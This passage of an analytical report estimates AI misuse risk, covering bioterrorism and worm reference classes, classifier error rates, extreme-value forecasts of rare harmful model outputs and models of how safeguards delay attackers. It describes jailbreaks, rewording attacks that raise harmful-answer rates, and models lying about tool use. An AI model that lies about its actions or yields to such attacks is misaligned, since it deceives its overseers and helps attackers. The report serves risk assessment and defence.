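The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. No terrorist caused an epidemic in the 35 years from 1990 to 2024, so the 95% upper bound is 3/35, or 8.6% a year. Starting in 1945 gives 80 years and a bound of 3.8%. A modeller who thinks hardly anyone could have built a virus before 2000 would count only 25 years and get a bound of 12%.

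All three bounds are far above Righetti's estimates of 0.15% a year for the baseline and 1.05% for the AI scenario. The probability of 35 years without an epidemic would be 95% if the true chance were 0.15% a year, and 69% if it were 1.05%. The historical record therefore does little to distinguish between the two estimates. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.15% only after 2,000 years without an attack.

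A Bayesian calculation gives a best estimate as well as a bound, but it needs a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the record. One convenient kind of prior acts like $b$ imaginary years containing $a$ events. After $n$ real years with $k$ events, the estimated chance per year is

$$\frac{a + k}{b + n}$$

Here are the results for three priors after 35 years with no epidemic:

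| Prior | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Every yearly chance from 0% to 100% equally likely ($a = 1$, $b = 2$) | 50% | 2.7% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that favours extreme values ($a = 0.5$, $b = 1$) | 50% | 1.4% |
| About one epidemic in 500 years ($a = 1$, $b = 500$) | 0.20% | 0.19% |

Nobody thinks terrorists had a 50% chance of causing an epidemic each year, as the first two priors imply, though statisticians often use these priors because they seem neutral. Someone who starts with the third prior learns almost nothing from the 35-year record. The record can rule out a high rate, but below a few per cent a year the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

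These calculations also assume that the chance of an attack is the same every year. If there were no attacks because nobody had the skills, the record is a poor guide to a period when AI provides those skills.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that an estimator treats as comparable. Righetti's appendix covers several for estimating how often people would try to start an epidemic. The table shows the rate for five of them, calculated by dividing the number of cases by the number of people and years.

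| Past cases | Cases | People × years | Rate per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremists since 1970 who might have wanted an epidemic weapon and had STEM degrees | 2.5 | 21 million × 55 | 0.002 |
| Plots to kill a US president since 1945 | 32 | 175 million × 79 | 0.002 |
| Individuals with degrees who sought a biological agent other than a toxin | 6.5 | 21 million × 30 | 0.010 |
| Public mass shootings in the US, 1976–2018 | 158 | 250 million × 43 | 0.015 |
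| Airline pilots who tried to crash their own flights, since 1970 | 6 | 333,000 × 55 | 0.33 |

(The fractions are estimates. For example, Righetti knew the education of only about half of the 13 individuals, and at least half of those had a degree.)

The highest rate is about 150 times the lowest. Chance adds much less uncertainty. With 13 recorded cases, the 95% range for the underlying number is about 7 to 22, a factor of three. Collecting more cases of the same kind therefore wouldn't resolve the disagreement about which kind is relevant.

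Each class also differs from epidemic terrorism in an obvious way. A pilot can crash a plane on impulse, but building a virus takes months. There is only one president at a time, protected by bodyguards, whereas someone starting an epidemic doesn't need to reach a particular victim. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism must be more than ten times as rare as deliberate crashes or mass shootings, and uses their rates as upper limits.

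### How Righetti sets the intent term

For the intent term, $R$, Righetti counts only people who put in at least a month of serious effort, since building a virus takes at least that long. The baseline values are 0.3 per million a year for biology PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The 90% intervals for biology PhDs and STEM graduates extend tenfold in each direction.

The PhDs get the highest rate because they know the option exists and are more likely to succeed, which makes an attempt more tempting. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. Righetti also had survey answers from biosecurity experts and superforecasters, but gave them less weight than the reference classes. Some answers looked absurd, including two that put the rate at one person in a thousand.

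The graduates' rate of 0.03 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. In the main text, Righetti uses plots against US presidents to suggest a rate of about 0.1 per million, citing "~32 per 400M people-years". But the appendix gives one plot per 400 million people a year, or about 0.0025 per million, which agrees with the table above. The main text seems to have counted the 32 plots twice. The appendix's overall estimate is one person in a billion a year, or 0.001 per million, with a range up to 0.02, which is still below 0.03. The appendix may come from an earlier draft.

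Using an attempt rate of 0.001 for graduates and others, and leaving the rate for PhDs at 0.3, lowers the baseline chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.12% a year. If AI then doubles the lower rates, as Righetti assumes, the chance with AI is 0.3% a year instead of 1.4%. PhDs would account for most of the risk in both scenarios, and a trial that measured gains for graduates would matter much less.

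Applying Righetti's published rates to everyone in the three groups gives 2.6 serious attempts a year, mostly by the 200 million people with neither kind of degree. The databases record 0.4 a year by individuals. The difference can be explained only if most attempts leave no public trace, or if people who can't build a virus seldom try.

### Few willing or few able?

Whether Righetti is right to double the intent of graduates and others in the AI scenario depends on why attempts are rare now.

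One explanation is that attackers prefer simpler weapons. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb gets it with far less work. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters, which may be why al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax. Lone attackers usually choose simpler plots, and COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or ISIS more interested in biological weapons. If this explanation is right, making viruses easier to build would barely change the number of attempts.

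The other explanation is that few people can do it. Some of Righetti's sources said that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, and Ted Kaczynski, an American who killed people with mail bombs, might have chosen viruses if modern biology had been within their reach. A person acting alone may also care less about killing supporters, because they have few.

The preference for simpler weapons seems to explain why organised groups have held back better than it explains what every isolated individual would do, and Righetti's scenario concerns individuals and groups of up to five. The table shows how much this matters when everything else in the AI scenario stays the same.

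| Effect of AI on the intent of graduates and others | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Doubles it (Righetti's assumption) | 1.4% |
| Multiplies it by 10 | About 6% |

Righetti leaves the PhDs' intent unchanged, although the AI doubles their chance of success in the laboratory. This is a little inconsistent, because the graduates' intent does respond to success, but treating PhDs the same way would raise the total by only about 4%.

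A bigger disagreement is about who wants to attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises an argument by Holden Karnofsky that few people both know how to make a bioweapon and want to use one, so AI is dangerous because it could give would-be attackers the skills. Righetti instead assumes that skilled people are the most likely to attack. If the PhDs were only as willing to attack as the graduates, the baseline would fall by more than 60%, and the AI scenario would multiply the number of attacks by 18 instead of 8. Karnofsky's view therefore implies less risk today and a larger proportional effect from AI.

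According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), AI is likely to increase both how often attacks are attempted and how often they succeed, but the evidence is thin, particularly for catastrophic biological terrorism.

### Computer worms as a test

Worms provide some evidence about willingness because they became much harder to make within a few years. Of the 17 major worms in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, 13 date from 1999 to 2004. Individuals made or probably made eight of those 13, a group made one, and the makers of the other four are unknown. Security then improved as email filters began to catch most unwanted mail, and Microsoft made updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Later worms came from groups in 2007 and 2008 and from states in 2017.

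This pattern suggests that many people were willing to release worms and stopped when they no longer could. Worms were included in the dataset based on unreliable damage figures, but Halstead and Righetti found separate evidence that many of the early worms infected huge numbers of computers. The pattern is weaker evidence about willingness to do severe harm, because some worm writers seem to have wanted to show off their skill and only two of the 13 early worms destroyed data.

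The two worms of 2017 used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Individuals had access to the same exploits but did not launch a worm on that scale. Either the rest of the work was still too hard or few people wanted to do it, and this episode is not enough to tell which.

Attackers' later behavior fits the preference explanation better. North Korea earned only about $250,000 from its worm, WannaCry, but stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in targeted thefts. It has not released a comparable worm since, though it may also have lacked the means. The criminals behind the 2008 worm, Conficker, infected about 10 million computers but never used them for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention.

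Halstead and Righetti define willingness as the probability that at least one member of a class would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if able. They estimate it at 99% for hobbyists, and the median expert estimates 90%. These probabilities describe a whole class, so they have to be converted to rates per person before they can be compared with the 0.03 per million for graduates in the bioterrorism model. If each of $N$ people is willing with probability $w$, the chance that at least one is willing is $1 - (1-w)^N$. With the survey's figure of about a million hobbyists, 90% corresponds to 2.3 willing people per million and 99% to 4.6. These rates are 75 to 150 times the rate for graduates, which is plausible because damaging computers takes less malice than starting an epidemic.

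The estimates differ widely for teams of ten experienced hackers. The authors put willingness at 4%, while the median expert put it at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. Halstead and Righetti know of no such group that released a worm intending broad destruction, so there is no past rate that could narrow the disagreement.

### Where attempts are plentiful

Most cyberattacks are common enough to count, which Anterola and colleagues regard as a difference in kind from biological attacks. Modellers can use breach reports and similar records to correct wrong estimates of the number of cyberattacks, their success rate or their damage. For sophisticated biological attacks, they can only ask how a hypothetical attacker would fare.

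SaferAI assumes 2,000 attempts a year in its model of ransomware against small companies. At that volume, chance would usually change the yearly count by no more than about 4%. The definition of an attempt can change it far more. If criminals email 10,000 employees and get into one company, that could count as 10,000 attempts or one. Either definition is acceptable as long as the success rate uses the same one.

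AI can also raise the number of cyberattacks even if no more people want to carry them out. Suppose 100 criminals each work 2,000 hours a year and spend 100 hours on each attempt, so together they make 2,000 attempts a year. If AI halves the work, they can make 4,000, unless something else takes up their time. Halstead and Righetti point out that negotiating ransoms with many victims takes a lot of time. If 6.4% of attempts succeed and each success takes 500 hours of negotiation, that adds an average of 32 hours per attempt. Halving the hacking time then cuts the total per attempt from 132 hours to 82, so the number of attempts rises by 61% instead of doubling.

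Reports of real attackers using AI have begun to appear, but they are hard to turn into a rate. Halstead and Righetti ran a second wave of their survey partly to let respondents consider Anthropic's 2025 report on the misuse of its models for cyberattacks. But they also lengthened the period in the questions from three months to twelve, and fewer experts took part, so any change in the answers can't be attributed to the report. For terrorism, Righetti notes that some extremists have experimented with AI, and links to lessons from the 2025 bombing in Palm Springs, California. Even when an attacker consulted a chatbot, investigators would have to work out whether that person would have attacked without it.

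A developer can look for misuse on its own service, but not for what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. It may also find more misuse one year because it looked harder. Even a complete count of attempts made with AI wouldn't show how many attempts AI added. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts one year, 100 of them with AI, and 1,100 the next, 400 of them with AI. Attempts with AI have quadrupled, but attempts without it have fallen from 900 to 700, probably because some criminals switched to AI. If nothing else changed between the two years, AI added 100 attempts, raising $f$ by 10%.

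## Small misuse rates across many users

A chatbot can attract a lot of misuse even if almost none of its users mean any harm. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If $N$ people use a service and each has a probability $p$ of misusing it in a certain way within a year, then

$$\text{expected cases} = N \times p \qquad\qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}$$

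The table shows the results for 1.2 billion users and invented values of $p$.

| Chance that a user misuses the service in a year | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1 million | 1,200 | Almost 100% |
| One in 10 million | 120 | Almost 100% |
| One in 100 million | 12 | Over 99.99% |
| One in 1 billion | 1.2 | 70% |
| One in 10 billion | 0.12 | 11% |

If $p$ were ten times higher or lower than one in 10 million, the expected number of cases, $Np$, would also be ten times higher or lower, but the chance of at least one case would stay near 100%. That chance is informative only when $Np$ is close to or below 1.

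### Why the multiplication can mislead

In the formula, $p$ depends mostly on who the users are, rather than on the service itself. If a service doubles its users by signing up schools and offices, it may gain hardly any attackers, so $p$ would roughly halve and the number of cases would stay about the same. A small service that is popular with criminals could have more cases than one a hundred times its size.

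A few people may also account for most of the misuse. Suppose the expected number of cases is 12, but each person who misuses the service does so 40 times. The expected number of such people is then 0.3, and the chance of any misuse is 26%, compared with 99.99% if each case came from a different person.

Some attempts at misuse also do no harm because the person lacks the skill to carry them out. Applied to 1.2 billion users, Righetti's baseline rates for people without a science degree give 12 serious attempts a year to start an epidemic, but only about 0.004 attacks a year, or one every 250 years. Counting each attempt as an attack would overstate the risk by a factor of about 3,000.

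### What account bans reveal about misuse

Nobody has measured $p$ for serious misuse. The closest figure developers publish is the number of accounts they ban. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for January to June 2025 (August 2025 edition), and 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

These totals combine every kind of violation, so they don't show how many people sought help with an attack. The January 2026 edition says the company may ban accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, which has little to do with dangerous intent. One person can also have several banned accounts.

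The counts also depend on the detection tools. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, and 5,005 in the second half. The first report describes a tool that recognises known images, while the second also mentions classifiers, which can sort content they have not seen before. Misuse may have risen, but probably not eightfold in six months, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the increase came from better detection.

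### Most flagged users are innocent

Better classifiers would not make $p$ easy to measure, because rare misuse is hard to find without also flagging many innocent people. Suppose 120 of 1.2 billion users are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 108 attackers and about 1.2 million innocent users, so only one flagged user in 11,000 is an attacker. In general,

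$$\text{share of flagged users who are guilty} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $s$ is the share of attackers the classifier catches and $f$ is its false-positive rate, the share of innocent users it flags. For half of the flagged users to be guilty, $f$ would have to be about 9 in 100 million. By the rule of three, a developer would need to run the classifier on about 33 million innocent users without a single false flag to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

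A second classifier helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave 97 attackers and 1,200 innocent users flagged. But a toxicology student or a crime novelist who sets off the first classifier will probably set off the second.

People could review the flagged accounts instead. At 10 minutes each, 1.2 million accounts would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 people, which a large company could afford. But if the reviewers mistook 1% of the innocent users for attackers, that would be 12,000 people, more than 100 for every attacker.

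The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to a flagged user. Refusing to answer one question does little harm to an innocent user, but a ban or a report to the police can do serious harm. The small harms from refusals still add up when a classifier checks every message. At a billion messages a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a million wrong refusals a day.

Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to 3.3% of the number of appeals. If 3.3% of all bans were wrong, about 47,000 accounts would have been banned by mistake. The true number could be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, if reviewers upheld some wrong bans. Most of the bans are probably for violations far more common than planning an attack, so a much larger share of the flagged users would be guilty than in a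 search for attack planners.

### Forecasting rare answers

A model that refuses a harmful request almost every time may still answer it occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they sampled one answer to each, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

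A developer can't test billions of queries before a release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast the rare failures from a much smaller test, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as the worst flood in a century. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect perhaps 1,000 test queries of the kind that users will send.
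2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Turn each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
4. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line in this extreme range, so fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ to the ten points.
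5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, where $n$ is the number of queries expected after release:

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Converting $Q$ back to a probability gives a forecast for the most dangerous of the $n$ queries.

Suppose the tenth most dangerous of 1,000 test queries works once in $10^6$ tries and the most dangerous works once in $10^4$. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the one-in-100 query and the one-in-1,000 query. If the straight line continues, the exponent falls by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries would then work 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 would work 1.7% of the time, although no test query worked more than 0.01% of the time.

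To estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, Jones and colleagues combine the individual probabilities:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if the chance for each query is tiny. A million independent queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer on average and have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

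### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones's team tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all test sizes. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

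However, the average error across all test sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the forecasts also estimated the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key term. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5.

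The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. This was true in the experiments because a language model wrote all the queries. Real attackers change their wording when a request fails, and they share what works. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. A test set that lacks the effective wording can make the forecast far too low.

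The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most about a thousand. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend holds that far.

### Newer methods

Angell's team reduces the number of samples needed for the second step. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample answers from the altered model. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

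Their method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such probabilities without that access. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method from Jones's team to AI agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst behaviour.

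OpenAI instead makes the test queries as realistic as possible. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). It then measures how often unwanted behaviour occurs, such as lying about the use of tools, and compares this with the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of behaviour. The estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5 and, at worst, by roughly a factor of ten. Most of the error, especially in the worst cases, came from imperfect simulation of things like web searches rather than from changes in what users asked.

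These results support using past conversations to predict common failures. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day. Users may also behave differently when a new model has new abilities, and the people most interested in a new dangerous ability may not appear in the old conversations.

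### Safeguards as a factor

To include safeguards in a risk model, an estimator can split the help that attackers get into three factors:

$$\text{help obtained} = \text{requests} \times \text{share that get through} \times \text{usefulness}$$

Usefulness runs from 0 for a worthless answer to 1 for an answer as good as the model would give without safeguards. If 120 attackers make 50 requests each, 2% of the requests get through, and those answers have a usefulness of 0.5, the attackers get the equivalent of 60 full answers, compared with 6,000 without safeguards. Bans reduce the number of requests, filters reduce the share that get through, and vague answers reduce usefulness.

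Sixty answers could help 60 people a little or one person a lot, so the total alone doesn't determine the harm. The harm also depends on how many answers an attack needs. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of getting through, each blocked try carries a 1% chance of a ban, and a banned attacker can't return. An attacker who needs one answer gets it 67% of the time, while one who needs 20 different answers gets them all only 0.03% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer any request, the chance of getting all 20 rises to 67%, because only the first answer is hard to get.

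Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure safeguards by the time they cost an attacker. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each one takes. A separate test estimates how much time a ban would add. The yearly harm is then

$$R = a \, D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the average damage from a success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after spending time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards don't change what an attacker can eventually do in this model, only how long it takes. If an attack needs 20 days with an unguarded model and getting around the safeguards adds 50, the attacker reaches on day 70 the chance of success that would otherwise come on day 20. If 30% of attackers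 would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 70, the safeguards cut the number who get that far to a sixth.

Clymer's team calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and says that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative. One false assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a published jailbreak might tempt more people to try. The team also says the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, which agrees with the ban calculation above.

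### Many small harms and one catastrophe

A filter that stops most misuse is much more reassuring when each misuse does little harm than when a single one could cause a catastrophe. Suppose users would otherwise commit 1,200 frauds a year, costing $10,000 each. A filter that stops 90% of them cuts the annual loss from $12 million to $1.2 million. The developer can also count the remaining frauds each month and improve the filter.

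Suppose attackers would cause an average of 12 catastrophes a year without a filter, an unrealistically high number that makes the effect easy to see. A filter that stops 90% of them reduces the average to 1.2, which still leaves a 70% chance of at least one in a year. A filter that stops 99% leaves an 11% chance, and one that stops 99.9% leaves about 1%. The developer can't tune the filter by counting catastrophes and has to rely on testers' results and on attempts that failed.

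Safeguards can also fail for everyone at once. If the 99.9% filter stops working for one week because someone publishes a jailbreak, users commit about 23 extra frauds, which cost $230,000. If an attacker can get all the necessary help within that week, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from about 1% to 21%. If the attack needs months of help, the developer has time to repair the filter. When Clymer's team simulated such a failure with example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that responded within a month would have stayed below it.

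## How much harm a successful attack does

The formula for expected harm also includes $h$, the average harm done by a successful attack. This average can be much higher than the loss in a typical case. Suppose hackers cost 99 companies $1 million each and one company $500 million. The median loss is $1 million, but the average is about $6 million. Multiplying the number of successful attacks by the median loss would miss about five-sixths of the damage.

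### Power laws

Some kinds of harm vary so much in size that a few events account for most of the total. A common description of this pattern is the power law:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{a}$$

Here $X$ is the size of an event, $x_{\min}$ is the smallest size to which the law applies, and $a$ is the exponent. Events ten times as large are ten times as rare if $a = 1$ and a hundred times as rare if $a = 2$. People's heights don't follow such a law. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) estimates that if they did, with the same average as now, about 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

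The exponent determines how much large events add to the average. Events ten times as large are $10^a$ times as rare, so they add $10^{1-a}$ times as much. With $a = 2$, losses of $10–100 million add a tenth as much as losses of $1–10 million. With $a = 1$, every tenfold range adds the same amount. The ranges go on forever, so the average has no finite value. With $a$ below 1, each range adds more than the one below it. The average is therefore

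$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{a-1}\,x_{\min} \quad \text{if } a > 1, \text{ and infinite otherwise}$$

Real losses are finite, but when the exponent $a$ is below 1, the average of past events never settles, because sooner or later an event larger than any before raises it again. In a long record, the total harm is on average about $1/(1-a)$ times the harm from the largest event. When $a$ is between 1 and 2, the distribution's mean is finite but its variance is infinite, so the average of past events settles very slowly.

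The table compares two invented power laws for the cost of a cyberattack, both with a median of $1 million.

| | $a = 3$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Average loss | $1.2 million | $5.9 million |
| Loss that 1 attack in 100 exceeds | $3.7 million | $35 million |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $100 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 320 |
| Expected harm from 20 attacks a year | $24 million | $117 million |

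Past data may not show the higher average. With $a = 1.1$, a record of 100 attacks has a 50% chance of containing no loss above $49 million, and losses below that size contribute only $2.1 million of the $5.9 million average.

### Deaths in terrorist attacks

Clauset's team used a worldwide database of terrorist attacks from 1968 to June 2006, which listed 9,101 fatal attacks with an average of 4.35 deaths. The deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people. The team fitted a power law by maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. The law applied to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, and $a$ was 1.38, with a standard error of 0.06. (The paper gives 2.38 because it describes the probability of each size rather than the probability of exceeding it.) A test of the gap between the data and the fitted curve found a good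 match for the power law but rejected a log-normal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

Under the fit, the 2001 attack looks like less of an outlier. The chance that an attack with at least 12 deaths kills 2,749 or more people is $(12/2749)^{1.38}$, or about 1 in 1,800. Among 547 such attacks, the chance of at least one that large is about 26%.

It is much less clear that the curve extends to engineered epidemics. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares terrorism with earthquakes, where common small events help predict rare large ones because the same physical process produces both. Bombs and contagious viruses do harm in very different ways, so deaths from bombs provide little information about how many people a virus might kill.

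### Deaths in epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median was 76,000 deaths and the average was 4.9 million. The deadliest killed at least 137 million, nearly 40% of the deaths in the dataset. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated a tail exponent of 0.62, which implies an infinite average.

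An epidemic's death toll cannot exceed the world population, so they set an upper limit of 7.7 billion, the population in 2020. They transformed the data so that this limit moved to infinity, fitted the curve, and converted the result back. The average for epidemics above the threshold was then 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. With the smaller epidemics included, the average was 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

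The result depends heavily on the limit. Setting the limit at 1 billion deaths in the same formula lowers the average above the threshold from 20.1 million to about 9 million. No known epidemic has killed anywhere near 1 billion people, so a modeller has to choose the limit on grounds other than past death tolls, such as how well people could isolate themselves.

The exponent is also uncertain. The standard error that Cirillo and Taleb report implies a 95% range for $a$ of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values that imply a finite average. When they randomly changed each death toll by up to 20%, 10,000 times over, the estimated exponent stayed below 1. This shows that modest errors in the death tolls don't change the estimate much, but it still rests on only about 25 epidemics above the threshold. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed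 the same data and found that distributions without such heavy tails could fit them equally well. The data therefore don't show how much weight a risk model should give to epidemics larger than any on record, though it has to give them some.

### Deaths from an engineered epidemic

Righetti bases $D$, the number of deaths in a deliberate epidemic, on the record of natural ones. Marani and colleagues estimate an average of 2.2 million deaths a year while an epidemic lasts, and Glennerster and colleagues estimate 1.5 million. Righetti assumes that the epidemic lasts two years. A study of twentieth-century influenza pandemics gives about 20 million deaths per pandemic. Without that study, most of the averages are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. They fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if Righetti also leaves out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, so more than half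 of the average seems to come from these very rare events.

Righetti settles on 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. The upper end is below the roughly 20 million excess deaths that Righetti attributes to COVID-19. A log-normal curve with this interval gives less than a 1% chance that an epidemic kills more than 30 million people. But in the instructions to reviewers, Righetti put the yearly chance of a pandemic with 100,000 deaths at 5%, and of one with 30 million deaths at 1%. If these are the chances of a pandemic at least that large, one in five pandemics that kill at least 100,000 people kills at least 30 million. The average death toll of those pandemics would then be at least 6 million, more than twice Righetti's figure.

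Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones. Attackers may choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest, but they intend harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject specialists, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the natural record suggests.

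Righetti illustrates the effect of the tail by cutting off the same log-normal curve at 10 million deaths. This removes only 5% of outcomes but lowers the average from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. The cut is reasonable if there is a reason larger epidemics can't happen, but if the modeller just finds them hard to imagine, it makes the risk look smaller than it is.

### Putting a price on deaths

To compare epidemics with cyberattacks, Righetti converts deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, a figure based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. Righetti uses $8.75 million but also lists other values. The table applies these values to the 12,000 added deaths a year in the AI scenario.

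| Basis | Value per death | 12,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US government practice, adjusted for inflation | $8.75 million | $105 billion |
| $100,000 for each of 30 years of life lost | $3 million | $36 billion |
| Four times average world consumption for each of 30 years | $1.5 million | $18 billion |
| Scaled to income | $1.3 million | $16 billion |

Righetti says the AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which the report gives as $100 billion. That conclusion holds only with the US value, but the report's appendix marks $3 million as the preferred value.

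Epidemics also damage the economy. Righetti estimates this damage at $0.57 million per death, which adds less than 7% to the cost of a death at the US value but 44% at the lowest value in the table. At the US value, an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths costs about $23 trillion in total. Righetti's headline figure of $100 billion a year includes only deaths. It is also not adjusted for who loses the money, although losing $100 is far worse for a poor farmer than for a rich banker.

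### Damage from computer worms

Estimates of the damage from worms are already in dollars, but they aren't much more reliable. Halstead and Righetti found that many early figures came from consultancies that didn't publish their methods and had reasons to exaggerate. At one US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source put the damage from Melissa at more than $1 billion, while its maker admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high. Such errors matter a lot when losses follow a power law, because the largest losses determine the average.

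They therefore concentrate on two worms from 2017, NotPetya and WannaCry. For NotPetya, the only study they found with a published method counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion at their customers. This total may be too high, because some customers bought from rivals or only delayed their purchases. It may be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had 75% of the infections. Scaling up a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives only $2.6 billion. They settle on about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1–4 billion for WannaCry.

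Both worms could have done more damage. WannaCry contained a kill switch, a check for a certain web address that stopped the worm from encrypting files if the address was live. A researcher registered the address about seven hours into the attack, when the worm had infected about 230,000 computers. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage from worst-case versions in four ways:

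- **WannaCry without its kill switch:** if infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for 13 more hours and no computer had a patch, the worm would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers. At a constant cost per computer, the damage would be $3.9 trillion.
- **Ukraine's losses, applied to the world:** the minister's estimate was 0.5% of the country's yearly output. The same share of world output is $408 billion.
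- **Destroyed computers:** replacing 5% of the world's roughly 2 billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion, without counting lost business. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, half of what their own inputs imply.)
- **An insurer's scenarios:** Lloyd's modelled three attacks that would encrypt roughly 30–73 million computers and cost $85–193 billion.

Halstead and Righetti reject the trillion-dollar figure because defenders would disconnect and patch their systems, and the worm would run out of new computers to infect. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, since a company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have to stop work. They conclude that a worst-case version could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017.

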